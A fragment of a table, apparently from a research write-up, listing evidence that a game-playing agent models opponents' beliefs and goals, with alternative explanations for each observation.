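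| Each trait matches its own proxy best | The agent distinguishes between traits | Several separate tallies |
| Forecasts beat separate tallies for each situation | The agent has found patterns that those tallies miss | More complex behavioural rules |
| Notes describe what an opponent thinks | The agent can write about other minds | Phrases learned from poker writing |
| Editing a belief shifts play as predicted, beyond the rerun baseline | The agent acts on its belief | The belief may concern only behaviour |
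| Forecasts differ correctly for players with the same record but different knowledge or goals, across many unfamiliar cues | The agent tracks what others know or want, at least in the functional sense | A very large set of behavioural rules |
| The agent finds out what a target believes and reveals only the facts that will change its choice | The agent can plan using another's beliefs | Rules learned for this kind of game, unless it also succeeds in new ones |
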